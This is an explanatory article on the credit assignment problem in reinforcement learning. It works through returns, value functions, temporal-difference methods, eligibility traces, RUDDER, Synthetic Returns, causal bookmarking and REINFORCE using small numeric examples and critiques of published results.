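# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Assign Credit and Blame to Their Past Actions

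## Reinforcement learning and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The program tries an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that high numbers become more common. It is not given the right answer for every training example, as it would be in supervised learning. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and the steering of stratospheric balloons.

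Rewards often arrive late and don't show which actions led to them. A chess program may get a single −1 after losing a game of sixty moves, most of which were good. The training method then has to determine which moves to make less likely, and by how much. This is the credit assignment problem. "Credit" here includes blame, which is negative credit.

### Basic terms

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some *state* $S_t$, such as a position on a board or a place in a maze. The agent takes an *action* $A_t$ and receives a number called the *reward* $R_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. A penalty is a negative reward. Most of the theory assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

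The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, usually a set of probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{probability of taking action } a \text{ in state } s$$

If $\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{junction}) = 0.7$, the agent turns left at that junction 70% of the time. Learning ultimately changes these probabilities, directly or indirectly.

A *trajectory* is the record of one run, with states, actions and rewards in order:

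$$\tau = (S_0, A_0, R_0, S_1, A_1, R_1, \ldots)$$

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The sum starts at $t$ because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, which works as long as every run ends.

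A return describes one run. A *value function* describes what to expect over many:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways the run might continue. $V$ is the average return from a state when the agent follows its policy. $Q$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy from then on. Their difference is the *advantage*:

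$$\text{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Because it is relative, all the advantages may be close to zero in a state where every action leads to a high return, while the least bad action has a positive advantage in a state where every action leads to a low one. The advantage also depends on the policy. When the policy improves, $V$ rises, and an action that used to beat the average may fall below it.

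### A choice and a coin

A small example shows how much these quantities can differ from what an agent observes. An agent makes one decision. Action A gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 0. A fair coin flip, which the agent cannot affect, then adds 10 to the total reward on heads or subtracts 10 on tails. The policy picks A or B with equal probability, and there is no discounting. The record of a run contains the action, its reward and the result of the coin flip.

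| Action | Return on heads | Return on tails | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 10 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |

The value of the state is $V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, and subtracting it from each $Q$ gives the true advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The returns from single runs are far from these values. The better action returns 11 or −9 and the worse one returns 10 or −10, so a run with the worse action can earn more than a run with the better one. The choice between A and B accounts for about 0.25% of the variance in returns, and the coin accounts for the rest. The agent needs roughly 800 runs of each action for the gap between the two average returns to be two standard errors from zero.

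All of this is arithmetic on a record of the agent's past. Later sections address the separate question of whether the agent's evaluation involves anything more, such as felt regret.

### Minsky's statement of the problem

Minsky described the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), before most of the methods for solving it existed. He observed that a game of chess or checkers ends in a definite win or loss, but that the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and he asked how to divide the credit for a success among them. If a win took a million decisions, one could give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only in machines whose decisions were nearly independent of one another, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

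Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's program for writing other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to reappear in the same position. The method solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit, because it rewarded instructions one at a time, while a working program succeeds because groups of instructions fit together. He proposed rewarding the completion of smaller goals along the way and training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty, so that learning would depend less on a single result at the end.

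Researchers have restated his question many times since, and they agree on it only informally. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected the paraphrases and then tried to say what the quantity in question is. They define an assignment as a function

$$K(\text{context}, \text{action}, \text{goal}) = \text{influence of the action}$$

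and the credit assignment problem as the task of approximating some chosen $K$ from a limited stock of experience. $Q$ is one possible choice of $K$ and the advantage is another. (The word "temporal" in their title marks the limits of the subject: decisions spread out over time. Which connections inside a neural network deserve the credit, or which member of a team does, are related problems with their own literature.)

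The definition does not specify which $K$ should count as credit, and Pignatelli and colleagues do not claim to settle the question, but they show why the choice matters. In one of their examples, the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. If that move is right, every later move is also optimal by the usual standard, even though it contributes nothing. An agent can therefore have a perfect policy and still have no measure of which actions mattered. A measure of true causal influence would identify those actions and would hold up when the task changed, but it is hard to learn from observation. $Q$ is much easier to learn because it needs only the statistical link between actions and returns, but relying on that link also makes it more brittle.

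### Finding a success and learning from it

Credit assignment is easy to confuse with exploration. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) defines exploration as the problem of discovering useful data and credit assignment as the problem of incorporating it.

Researchers often illustrate the difference between exploration and credit assignment with a task called key-to-door. The agent must pick up a key, which earns nothing at the time, and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. An untrained agent will manage this only by luck. Exploration has to produce that first successful run. The credit assignment method then has to identify from that run that picking up the key made the reward possible. If it fails, the agent is unlikely to repeat the success.

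An agent that never learns to open the door may be failing to discover how or failing to assign credit when it succeeds, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Pignatelli and colleagues point to studies in which standard algorithms had a few successes in their data and still struggled to learn from them. Replaying the successes more often helped a great deal. Because replay adds no new discoveries, this suggests that the weakness in those cases was in assigning credit. They describe it as an open question how small the share of successful runs can be before a method stops learning, and they think the answer would be a good measure for comparing methods.

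### Four difficulties

Harutyunyan and colleagues give four reasons why, even after exploration has produced useful runs, it is still hard to tell from them what an action was worth.

**Variance.** The simplest way to estimate $Q$ is Monte Carlo estimation, which takes the action many times and averages the returns. This wastes data because each return includes all the randomness of its run. *Variance* is the scatter of an estimate from sample to sample, and *bias* is its systematic error, which more sampling does not remove. In the coin example, a single return from action A is an unbiased estimate of $Q(A) = 1$, since 11 and −9 average to 1, but it is off by 10 every time. A fixed guess of 0.5 for both actions has no variance and a squared error of 0.25, compared with 100 for a single return, but it is useless because it ranks A and B as equals. A method that reduces overall error may still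 erase the small difference between actions that the agent needs.

The simplest policy gradient methods credit an action with all the reward that follows it, then raise or lower the action's probability in proportion to that credit. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that this estimate of credit is unbiased but very noisy, so the agent needs a lot of experience. Subtracting a baseline, the reward the agent already expected, removes some of the noise.

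A method can reduce variance by not waiting for the end of the run. It counts the next reward or the next few, then uses its current estimate of the value of the state it has reached in place of the remaining rewards. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it relies on the temporal-difference error, the difference between one value estimate and the estimate made a step later. Bootstrapping introduces bias because any error in the value estimate carries over into the credit.

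Bootstrapping causes the worst bias when the agent cannot see the full state. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that lead to different states that look identical to the agent. The same next action then earns a different reward in each state. An agent that bootstraps from these states gives both the same average value and passes it back to both of the original actions, so more experience does not help it tell them apart. Waiting for the actual returns would reveal the difference and avoid the bias, but it would bring back the variance caused by irrelevant events along the way.

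Many methods spread credit backwards from a reward, giving more to recent actions than to distant ones. This is a reasonable guess about cause and effect, and it often works. It fails in key-to-door, where aimless steps taken shortly before the door opens receive more credit than picking up the key. These methods can't correct this error because elapsed time is their only measure of relevance.

The standard estimate of an action's value uses only runs that contain the action, so the agent learns nothing from a run about actions it didn't take. When the agent picks A, sees heads and earns 11, the estimate for A changes and the estimate for B doesn't. Yet the agent could tell from the record that the coin supplied 10 of the 11, and would have done so if the agent had picked B. Ideally, each run would improve the estimate for every action it provides information about.

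Pignatelli and colleagues object that a list of this kind mixes characteristics of tasks with those of methods. Reliance on time is a feature of certain methods, and the failure to learn about untaken actions is the lack of a method, so neither is a characteristic of the task itself. They prefer to sort tasks by *depth* (how many steps separate the decisive action from its result), *density* (how often actions affect the outcome) and *breadth* (how many different routes lead to the same result). Their scheme is better for comparing tasks, but the list of four is more useful for comparing methods, because each item is something a method might fix.

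### "What would happen" and "what would have happened"

Harutyunyan and colleagues label the last of their difficulties "no counterfactuals". In the theory of causation, that word has a stricter meaning. An *intervention* is a question about what happens if the agent takes an action, averaged over all chance events. A *counterfactual* is a question about what would have happened in this very run if the agent had taken another action and the chance events had been the same. Mesnard and colleagues point out that $Q$ can be used to answer only the question about intervention.

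Take the run in which the agent picked B, the coin fell tails and the return was −10. If the agent takes A, the average return is 1. Had it taken A in that run, the return would have been −9. Mesnard and colleagues set out the standard procedure for reaching the second figure, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from the record which chance events occurred. Here the coin fell tails.
2. Intervention: replace the action, B, with the alternative, A.
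3. Prediction: work out the result again with the chance events held fixed. A pays 1, tails takes 10, and the return is −9.

Anything that affects the result from outside the action counts as chance for this purpose, including the agent's own later choices.

In the coin example, the two questions have the same answer about the difference between the actions. A beats B by 1 on average, and would have done so in every run. The answers can differ when the coin affects which action pays more. If heads instead pays 10 for A and nothing for B, and tails does the reverse, each action is worth 5 on average. Both advantages are then zero, so the agent has no preference to learn. But after a run with A and tails, the counterfactual answer is that B would have earned 10 more.

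Counterfactuals also require more knowledge. Under the original rules, a record might hold only actions and returns, not the coin flips. Such a record, however long, could not distinguish the original world from one in which the coin works backwards for A, so that heads subtracts 10 and tails adds 10. In both worlds A returns 11 half the time and −9 half the time, so $Q(A)$ is 1. But in the run where the agent took B and got −10, taking A would have returned −9 in the original world and 11 in the other. Mesnard and colleagues point out that several causal models may fit the same data, so a counterfactual typically requires knowledge of how chance affects the outcome, whereas an agent can estimate $Q$ by trying the action and averaging the returns.

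## Passing a delayed reward back to earlier actions

The standard methods for crediting past actions estimate the value of each state or action and update that estimate from experience. They differ mainly in the target they move the estimate toward, which determines how quickly a reward changes the estimates for much earlier actions.

A chain of three states is enough to compare them. The agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and then to state 3, and its third move ends the run. It has only one action in each state. The first two moves earn 0 and the last earns 1, so without discounting the true value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0. The *learning rate* $\alpha$ is 0.5, so each update moves the old estimate halfway to its target.

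### Monte Carlo returns

Monte Carlo learning waits until the run is over and uses the actual return as the target:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(S_t)]$$

In the chain, the return from every state is 1. All three estimates rise to 0.5 after the first run, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, regardless of how far each state is from the reward.

This method works well on the chain because nothing in the chain is random. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a random event late in a run adds variance to the estimate for every earlier state from which the agent might reach it. Those states can grow exponentially in number with the delay, until they include nearly every state the agent could have been in.

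### The temporal-difference update

Temporal-difference learning bootstraps after a single step, so its target is the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. The resulting temporal-difference error, which neuroscientists have compared with dopamine signals in the brain, drives the update:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

In the chain, the reward now takes several runs to reach the first state:

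| After run | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first run, the first two moves are between states with estimates of zero, so their errors are zero. The last move produces an error of 1. In the second run, the agent moves from state 2 into a state with an estimate of 0.5, so $V(2)$ rises by half of that. $V(1)$ doesn't change until the third run.

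According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a state $i$ steps before the last one gets its first update in run $i+1$ at the earliest, and the size of that update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. A state ten steps before the last therefore first changes in the eleventh run, by about 0.0005. They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. In a fixed chain, learning is faster than this suggests, because later updates are much larger than the first. If the same arithmetic continues, the state ten steps back reaches an estimate of 0.5 after 21 runs. Delay slows learning more when chance or exploration sends the agent along a different path each time, because the value moves back one link only when the agent revisits that link.

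Each target contains a real reward as well as another estimate, so correcting one estimate towards another is not circular. Pignatelli and colleagues give the standard result that, when the agent updates all states at once with exact averages, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the estimates therefore approach the true values from any starting point.

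### Q-learning and Sarsa

State values tell an agent which action to choose only if it can predict where each action leads. Q-learning and Sarsa avoid this requirement by estimating $Q$ for each state and action. Both use a temporal-difference update:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[\text{target} - Q(S_t,A_t)]$$

The targets are:

$$\text{Sarsa: } R_t + \gamma\,Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$$

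$$\text{Q-learning: } R_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions. A variant called expected Sarsa averages the estimated values of the next actions, weighted by their probabilities under the policy.

The difference affects how much blame an earlier action gets for a later mistake. Suppose an action takes the agent to a narrow ledge, where a careful step leads to a return of 1 and a careless one to −1. The agent steps carefully 90% of the time. With accurate estimates and no discounting, Q-learning credits the earlier action with 1, because it assumes the agent will step carefully. Expected Sarsa credits it with $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. Ordinary Sarsa uses 1 or −1, depending on the step the agent took, and averages 0.8. Both forms of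 Sarsa therefore blame the earlier action for some of the agent's later carelessness, which is right only if the agent will go on being careless.

The Q-learning target does not depend on which action the agent took next, so the agent can also learn from old runs that a different policy produced. Basic Sarsa needs runs from the current policy.

### N-step returns and eligibility traces

An agent can compromise between Monte Carlo and one-step learning by counting $n$ real rewards before it switches to an estimate:

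$$G_t^{(n)} = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With $n=1$ this is the temporal-difference target. If $n$ reaches past the end of the run, it is the Monte Carlo return. The *λ-return* avoids choosing a single $n$ by averaging all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}$$

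Computed directly, this would require waiting for the end of the run. An *eligibility trace* gives nearly the same result while the run is still going. The agent keeps an extra number $e(s)$ for every state, as a fading record of how recently it was there. At each step it multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and applies the latest error to every state in proportion to its trace:

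$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

In the chain with $\lambda = 0.9$, the traces at the last move are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The error is 1, so the estimates after one run are 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5.

| Method | Stores, besides its estimates | Can first update | V(1), V(2), V(3) after one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | The whole run | At the end of the run | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
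| One-step temporal difference | The latest step | After the next state appears | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Q-learning | The latest step | After the next state appears | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Sarsa | The latest step and the next action | After the agent chooses its next action | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Two-step return | The last two steps | Two steps later | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Trace, λ = 0.9 | One extra number per state | After the next state appears | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 |

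(For Q-learning and Sarsa, the last column gives the value of the only action in each state.)

If the agent passes through the same state several times before a reward, adding 1 to that state's trace on each visit can make the trace large, so some implementations reset it to 1 instead. Watkins's version of Q-learning with traces sets all traces to zero whenever the agent explores by taking an action that it does not currently rate best, so a reward reaches back only as far as the last exploratory action.

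### Discounting as a guess about cause

A trace shrinks to $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ after $k$ steps, and a discounted return multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Both rules give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. This can blame the wrong action, although *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a good rule of thumb for many tasks, especially the popular benchmarks.

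Suppose an agent eats a poisonous mushroom, walks ten steps, and receives a penalty of −1 on the tenth. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the trace for eating has shrunk by then to $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, while the trace for the last step is 1, so the harmless last step gets almost three times as much blame as eating the mushroom.

More experience can correct this mistake if the state includes whether the agent has eaten the mushroom. The penalty comes whichever way the agent walks after eating, so every direction ends up with the same low value and an advantage of zero, while eating has a negative advantage.

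Discounting can also cause an error that experience does not correct. Suppose the mushroom tastes good, and eating it earns 0.5 at once. The total effect is −0.5, so the agent should leave the mushroom alone. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the penalty counts for only 0.35 when the agent chooses, so eating scores about +0.15 and the agent learns to do it every time. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would fix this, but every unrelated reward in between would then count in full, along with its variance.

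### RUDDER

Another approach is to move the reward to the moment of the decisive action, so that the agent has little need to pass credit back through time. RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards") tries to do this by training a second network to predict the return.

The network is an LSTM, a type that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what it has read. After each step it predicts the return of the whole run. The change in that prediction then becomes the reward for the step:

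$$\tilde{R}_t = \hat{g}_t - \hat{g}_{t-1}$$

Suppose an agent in the key-to-door task earns 1 for opening the door and has succeeded in 20% of its runs. The network's prediction starts at 0.2, rises to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key, stays there while the agent wanders, and rises to 1 when the door opens. The new rewards are 0.2 for the first step, 0.6 for taking the key, 0 for wandering and 0.2 for opening the door. They add up to 1, the original reward.

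If the final prediction is wrong, RUDDER adds a correction at the end so that the total still matches the true return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this keeps the best policies the same, even if the network distributes the reward badly. They also show that with an ideal distribution, the expected future reward after any action would be zero, so the agent could compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

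One obstacle is that the network may predict the return without using the action that earned it. In key-to-door, the state at the end of the run shows whether the agent has the key, so the network can predict the return from that state alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and address it by giving the network the differences between successive states instead. The key then appears in the input only at the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to keep that step in memory.

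Their task called The Choice tests whether RUDDER can find one important action among many irrelevant events. The first action puts the agent on one of two branches, and only one branch carries a bonus. After that, the agent's actions have no effect, and random moves add to or subtract from a reward that arrives at the end. The table gives the mean number of runs each method needed, over 100 trials:

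| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 171,572 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe it as exponentially faster than Q-learning as the delay grows, but Q-learning's run counts here do not rise exponentially. With a delay 3.5 times as long, Q-learning takes about 5.8 times as many runs, and each additional five steps of delay increases the count by a smaller percentage than the previous five.

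In another task, Trace-Back, the agent has to accept an immediate loss of 50 to receive 150 at the end. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 runs and Q-learning with traces about 187,000. The best method that added bonus rewards along the way needed about 36,000. The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge would solve this task very quickly.

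The results on 52 Atari video games are more mixed. Adding RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method, raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23, with each score averaged over three repeats. The gains were large in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the score rose from 56 to 192, and in Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious redistributed rewards. In Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end, RUDDER made no difference.

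A rise in the predicted return means the network has new information about the outcome, but the agent's action may not have caused the rise. In the coin example from the previous section, the prediction jumps by 10 when the coin lands heads, and whatever action the agent takes at that moment receives the 10. With an ideal distribution this does no lasting harm, because every action available in that state receives the same 10, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

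A coincidence in the data can do more harm. If the agent always passes a lamp on its way to the key, the network's prediction may rise at the lamp, which rewards the agent for walking past it. If a later run passes the lamp but skips the key, RUDDER's correction cancels that reward. The best policy doesn't change, but if the network's prediction doesn't reflect the missing key until the end of the run, the agent is again learning from a delayed signal.

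Several later methods divide the return differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return, and another that fits the rewards using random parts of a run to save computation. A third gives every step an equal share, like the million equal shares in Minsky's example. An equal split can still separate good actions from bad ones, but only by averaging over many runs, as Monte Carlo learning does.

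### Synthetic Returns

RUDDER divides up the return of a whole run. Synthetic Returns, the method of Raposo and colleagues, looks for links between a past state and one later reward. The agent keeps a memory of every state in the run so far and trains a model to predict each reward from the current state and the remembered ones:

$$R_t \approx b(S_t) + g(S_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(S_k)$$

Here $b$ is the part of the reward that the current state predicts by itself. The function $c$ is the contribution of a past state, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether past states matter at this moment. After training, $c$ needs only the state in front of the agent. The agent can therefore receive the estimated contribution as soon as it reaches a promising state, without waiting for the reward:

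$$\tilde{R}_t = w_1\,c(S_t) + w_2\,R_t$$

The researcher chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. An ordinary temporal-difference method then learns from $\tilde{R}_t$. It can use a low discount factor, because the bonus arrives close to the action it rewards.

Raposo and colleagues added this model to IMPALA, an existing learning agent, and compared the result with plain IMPALA. In their version of key-to-door, the agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps in a room where apples earn 1 each, and then reaches a door that earns 5 if the agent has the key. Both agents learned to collect the apples. Only the agent with Synthetic Returns learned to take the key consistently, and its bonus spiked when it picked up the key. In a version of the game Catch that withheld all rewards until 20 balls had fallen, the agent with Synthetic Returns reached a perfect score after 60 million steps,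 while plain IMPALA averaged 13 out of 20 after 200 million.

Raposo and colleagues' most prominent result is on Skiing, the Atari game in which RUDDER had made no difference. Their agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while plain IMPALA failed to learn. Agent57, an earlier agent, had needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run. However, the reported curves come from the best 4 of 40 runs with different settings, and they say that results varied considerably between runs. A fair estimate of the training needed would also count the steps used in the other 36 runs.

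The model that produces the bonuses is a regression on past states, so it cannot distinguish a cause from something that always accompanies it. If every run that includes the key also includes the lamp, the model can assign the door's reward of 5 to the key, to the lamp, or partly to each, and predict the reward equally well. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases nothing determines which state gets the credit. New runs can resolve the ambiguity only if the agent happens to encounter the key or the lamp without the other.

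This mistake could do more harm here than in RUDDER. The bonus is added to the real reward and is never subtracted later, so the total for a run can exceed what the agent earned. Raposo and colleagues found no practical problem from this double counting in their tasks, but the method has no guarantee like RUDDER's that the best policy will stay the same.

### Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking

RUDDER and Synthetic Returns can give some credit to any step. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) instead proposes selecting a few steps as causal and concentrating the credit on them. It presents two quite different versions of this idea.

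The version for small, fully visible tasks tests directly what an action changes. The state consists of separate components, and the agent counts how often each one changes after each of two actions. For one component, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of steps on which it changed under actions 0 and 1, let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the numbers of steps with each action, and let $p$ be the share for both actions together. The test divides the gap between the two shares by its standard error $s$:

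$$z = \frac{|p_1 - p_0|}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n_0} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_1}$$

If $z$ is above 4, the method classes the component as controlled by the agent. It records the situations in which such a component can change, and for each action in those situations it averages the whole-run return over the runs in which the agent took that action. It ignores components that change at random, so it can pool runs that differ only in those components. Outside the recorded situations, the agent acts at random.

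Selvakumar tested this on a watch-repair task adapted from an example in the RUDDER paper. The agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. It learns the profit or loss after another 50 steps, during which its actions have no effect. Repairing is profitable for two of the brands. Over 20 repeats, bookmarking took an average of 1,532 runs to make the right decision 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference. The test also identified the one controlled component correctly in every repeat.

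The task suits the method well because it has two actions, five components and only one decision that matters. The learning times also depend partly on the schedule. The agent has to try both actions at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 runs, and the 95% criterion uses an average over 750 runs. Nineteen of the 20 repeats finished within 25 runs of one another, probably for this reason, and the other took 7,757 runs.

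This is the only method in this section that tests for an effect of the action instead of relying on prediction. While the agent chooses at random, a difference in how often a component changes is good evidence that the action causes it. However, the test only looks for effects on the recorded state. If an action affected the reward without changing any recorded component, the method would not bookmark it, and the agent would keep choosing at random there.

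The second version is for language-model agents, and it drops the causal test. Selvakumar applied it in AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. The observations are free text with no fixed components to count, so the method bookmarks every turn in which the agent changes something in an app. It gives most weight to bookmarked turns whose output resembles the text at the end of the run.

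Bookmarking was compared with LOOP, a training method that gives every part of a run the same credit. In the final training batch, the success rate was 46% with bookmarking and 35% with LOOP. The bookmarking agent did better on tasks of medium difficulty (50% against 19%) and worse on easy ones (50% against 58%), and neither agent solved any hard tasks. Each figure comes from one training run, and Selvakumar describes the result as a demonstration, not a confirmation. The mix of tasks may also have raised the bookmarking agent's overall rate. It succeeded on half of the easy and medium tasks and none of the hard ones, so a 46% overall rate means that hard tasks made up about 8% of its batch, although Selvakumar puts their share at about 17%.

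Even a reliable improvement here would not show that the method had found the causes of success. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong phone number and then sends money to it. The lookup changes nothing in the app, so the method does not bookmark it and puts most of the blame on the payment, although the mistake was in the lookup.

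## How rewards and penalties change later choices

Q-learning and Sarsa change behaviour indirectly by updating value estimates. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. If two actions have estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, a penalty that lowers the first to 0.85 doesn't change which one the agent prefers, but a penalty that lowers it to 0.75 does. Policy gradient methods, which researchers also use to train language models, adjust the action probabilities directly, so each result can shift the policy a little.

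### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, is the simplest policy gradient method. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The method looks for the change in $\theta$ that most increases the average return over all possible trajectories. Without discounting, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

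where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory and $G(\tau)$ is its return. The derivation has four steps:

1. Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not what it earns. The gradient is therefore $\sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$.
2. The agent can't add up every trajectory, but it can sample some. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the sum is also an average over sampled trajectories: $\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)]$.
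3. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. Only $\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ remains, so the agent doesn't need to know how the environment works.
4. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so the return from time $t$ on, $G_t$, replaces the return of the whole run.

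For each action in a run, the update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A positive return moves $\theta$ that way, a negative return moves it the opposite way, and a larger return moves it further.

For a small number of actions, the policy can be a *softmax*, which gives each action a preference $\theta_a$ and converts the preferences into probabilities:

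$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

After an agent takes action $a$ and receives return $G$, its preference for $a$ changes by $\alpha G(1-\pi(a))$, and its preference for each other action $b$ changes by $-\alpha G\,\pi(b)$. Mesnard and colleagues point out that the probabilities of the other actions change only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

### One lucky return

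In the coin example, action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and a coin flip then adds 10 for heads or subtracts 10 for tails. Suppose both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%, and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent picks B, the coin lands heads, and the return is 10. The preference for B rises by $0.1 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and the preference for A falls by 0.5. The probability of B, the worse action, is now $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%.

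The table shows the probability of A after each possible first run. The last column gives this probability when the state's value, $V = 0.5$, is subtracted from the return before the update.

| First run | Return | P(A) afterwards | P(A) afterwards, with V subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 11 | 75% | 74% |
| A, tails | −9 | 29% | 28% |
| B, heads | 10 | 27% | 28% |
| B, tails | −10 | 73% | 74% |

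Half of the possible first runs move the policy sharply in the wrong direction. On average, the gap between the preferences still moves towards A, but only by 0.05, while a single run moves it by about 1. A much smaller learning rate would let the coin flips cancel out before they changed the policy much, but the agent would learn more slowly.

Subtracting $V$ barely helps here. The lucky run still lifts B to 72%, and the variance of the update falls by only about 0.25%. $V$ accounts for what the agent could expect before it acted, and the coin flip was unpredictable. (A later section covers baselines that use information from after the action.)

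### Baselines and relative penalties

The number subtracted from the return is the baseline, $b$. It may depend on the state but not on the action the agent takes there. Its average contribution to the update is then zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(a) = b\sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 for any $\theta$, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the coin example, subtracting 0.5 weakens the push towards whichever action the agent picks by the same amount. The agent picks A and B equally often, so the two effects cancel on average.

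A baseline can make a large difference when the returns share a predictable part. Suppose there is no coin, and A gives a reward of 101 while B gives 100. Without a baseline, either reward makes the agent much more likely to repeat the action it chose. If the agent picks B first, the probability of B jumps to 99.995%, and the agent would then try A only about once in 22,000 runs. With a baseline of 100.5, A's result counts as +0.5 and B's as −0.5, so either choice moves the policy slightly towards A. The average update is the same with or without the baseline.

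The agent received 100 for B but became less likely to choose it, because it had expected 100.5. Whether a return works as a reward or a penalty therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the return's sign. A return of −3 makes an action more likely if the agent expected −10.

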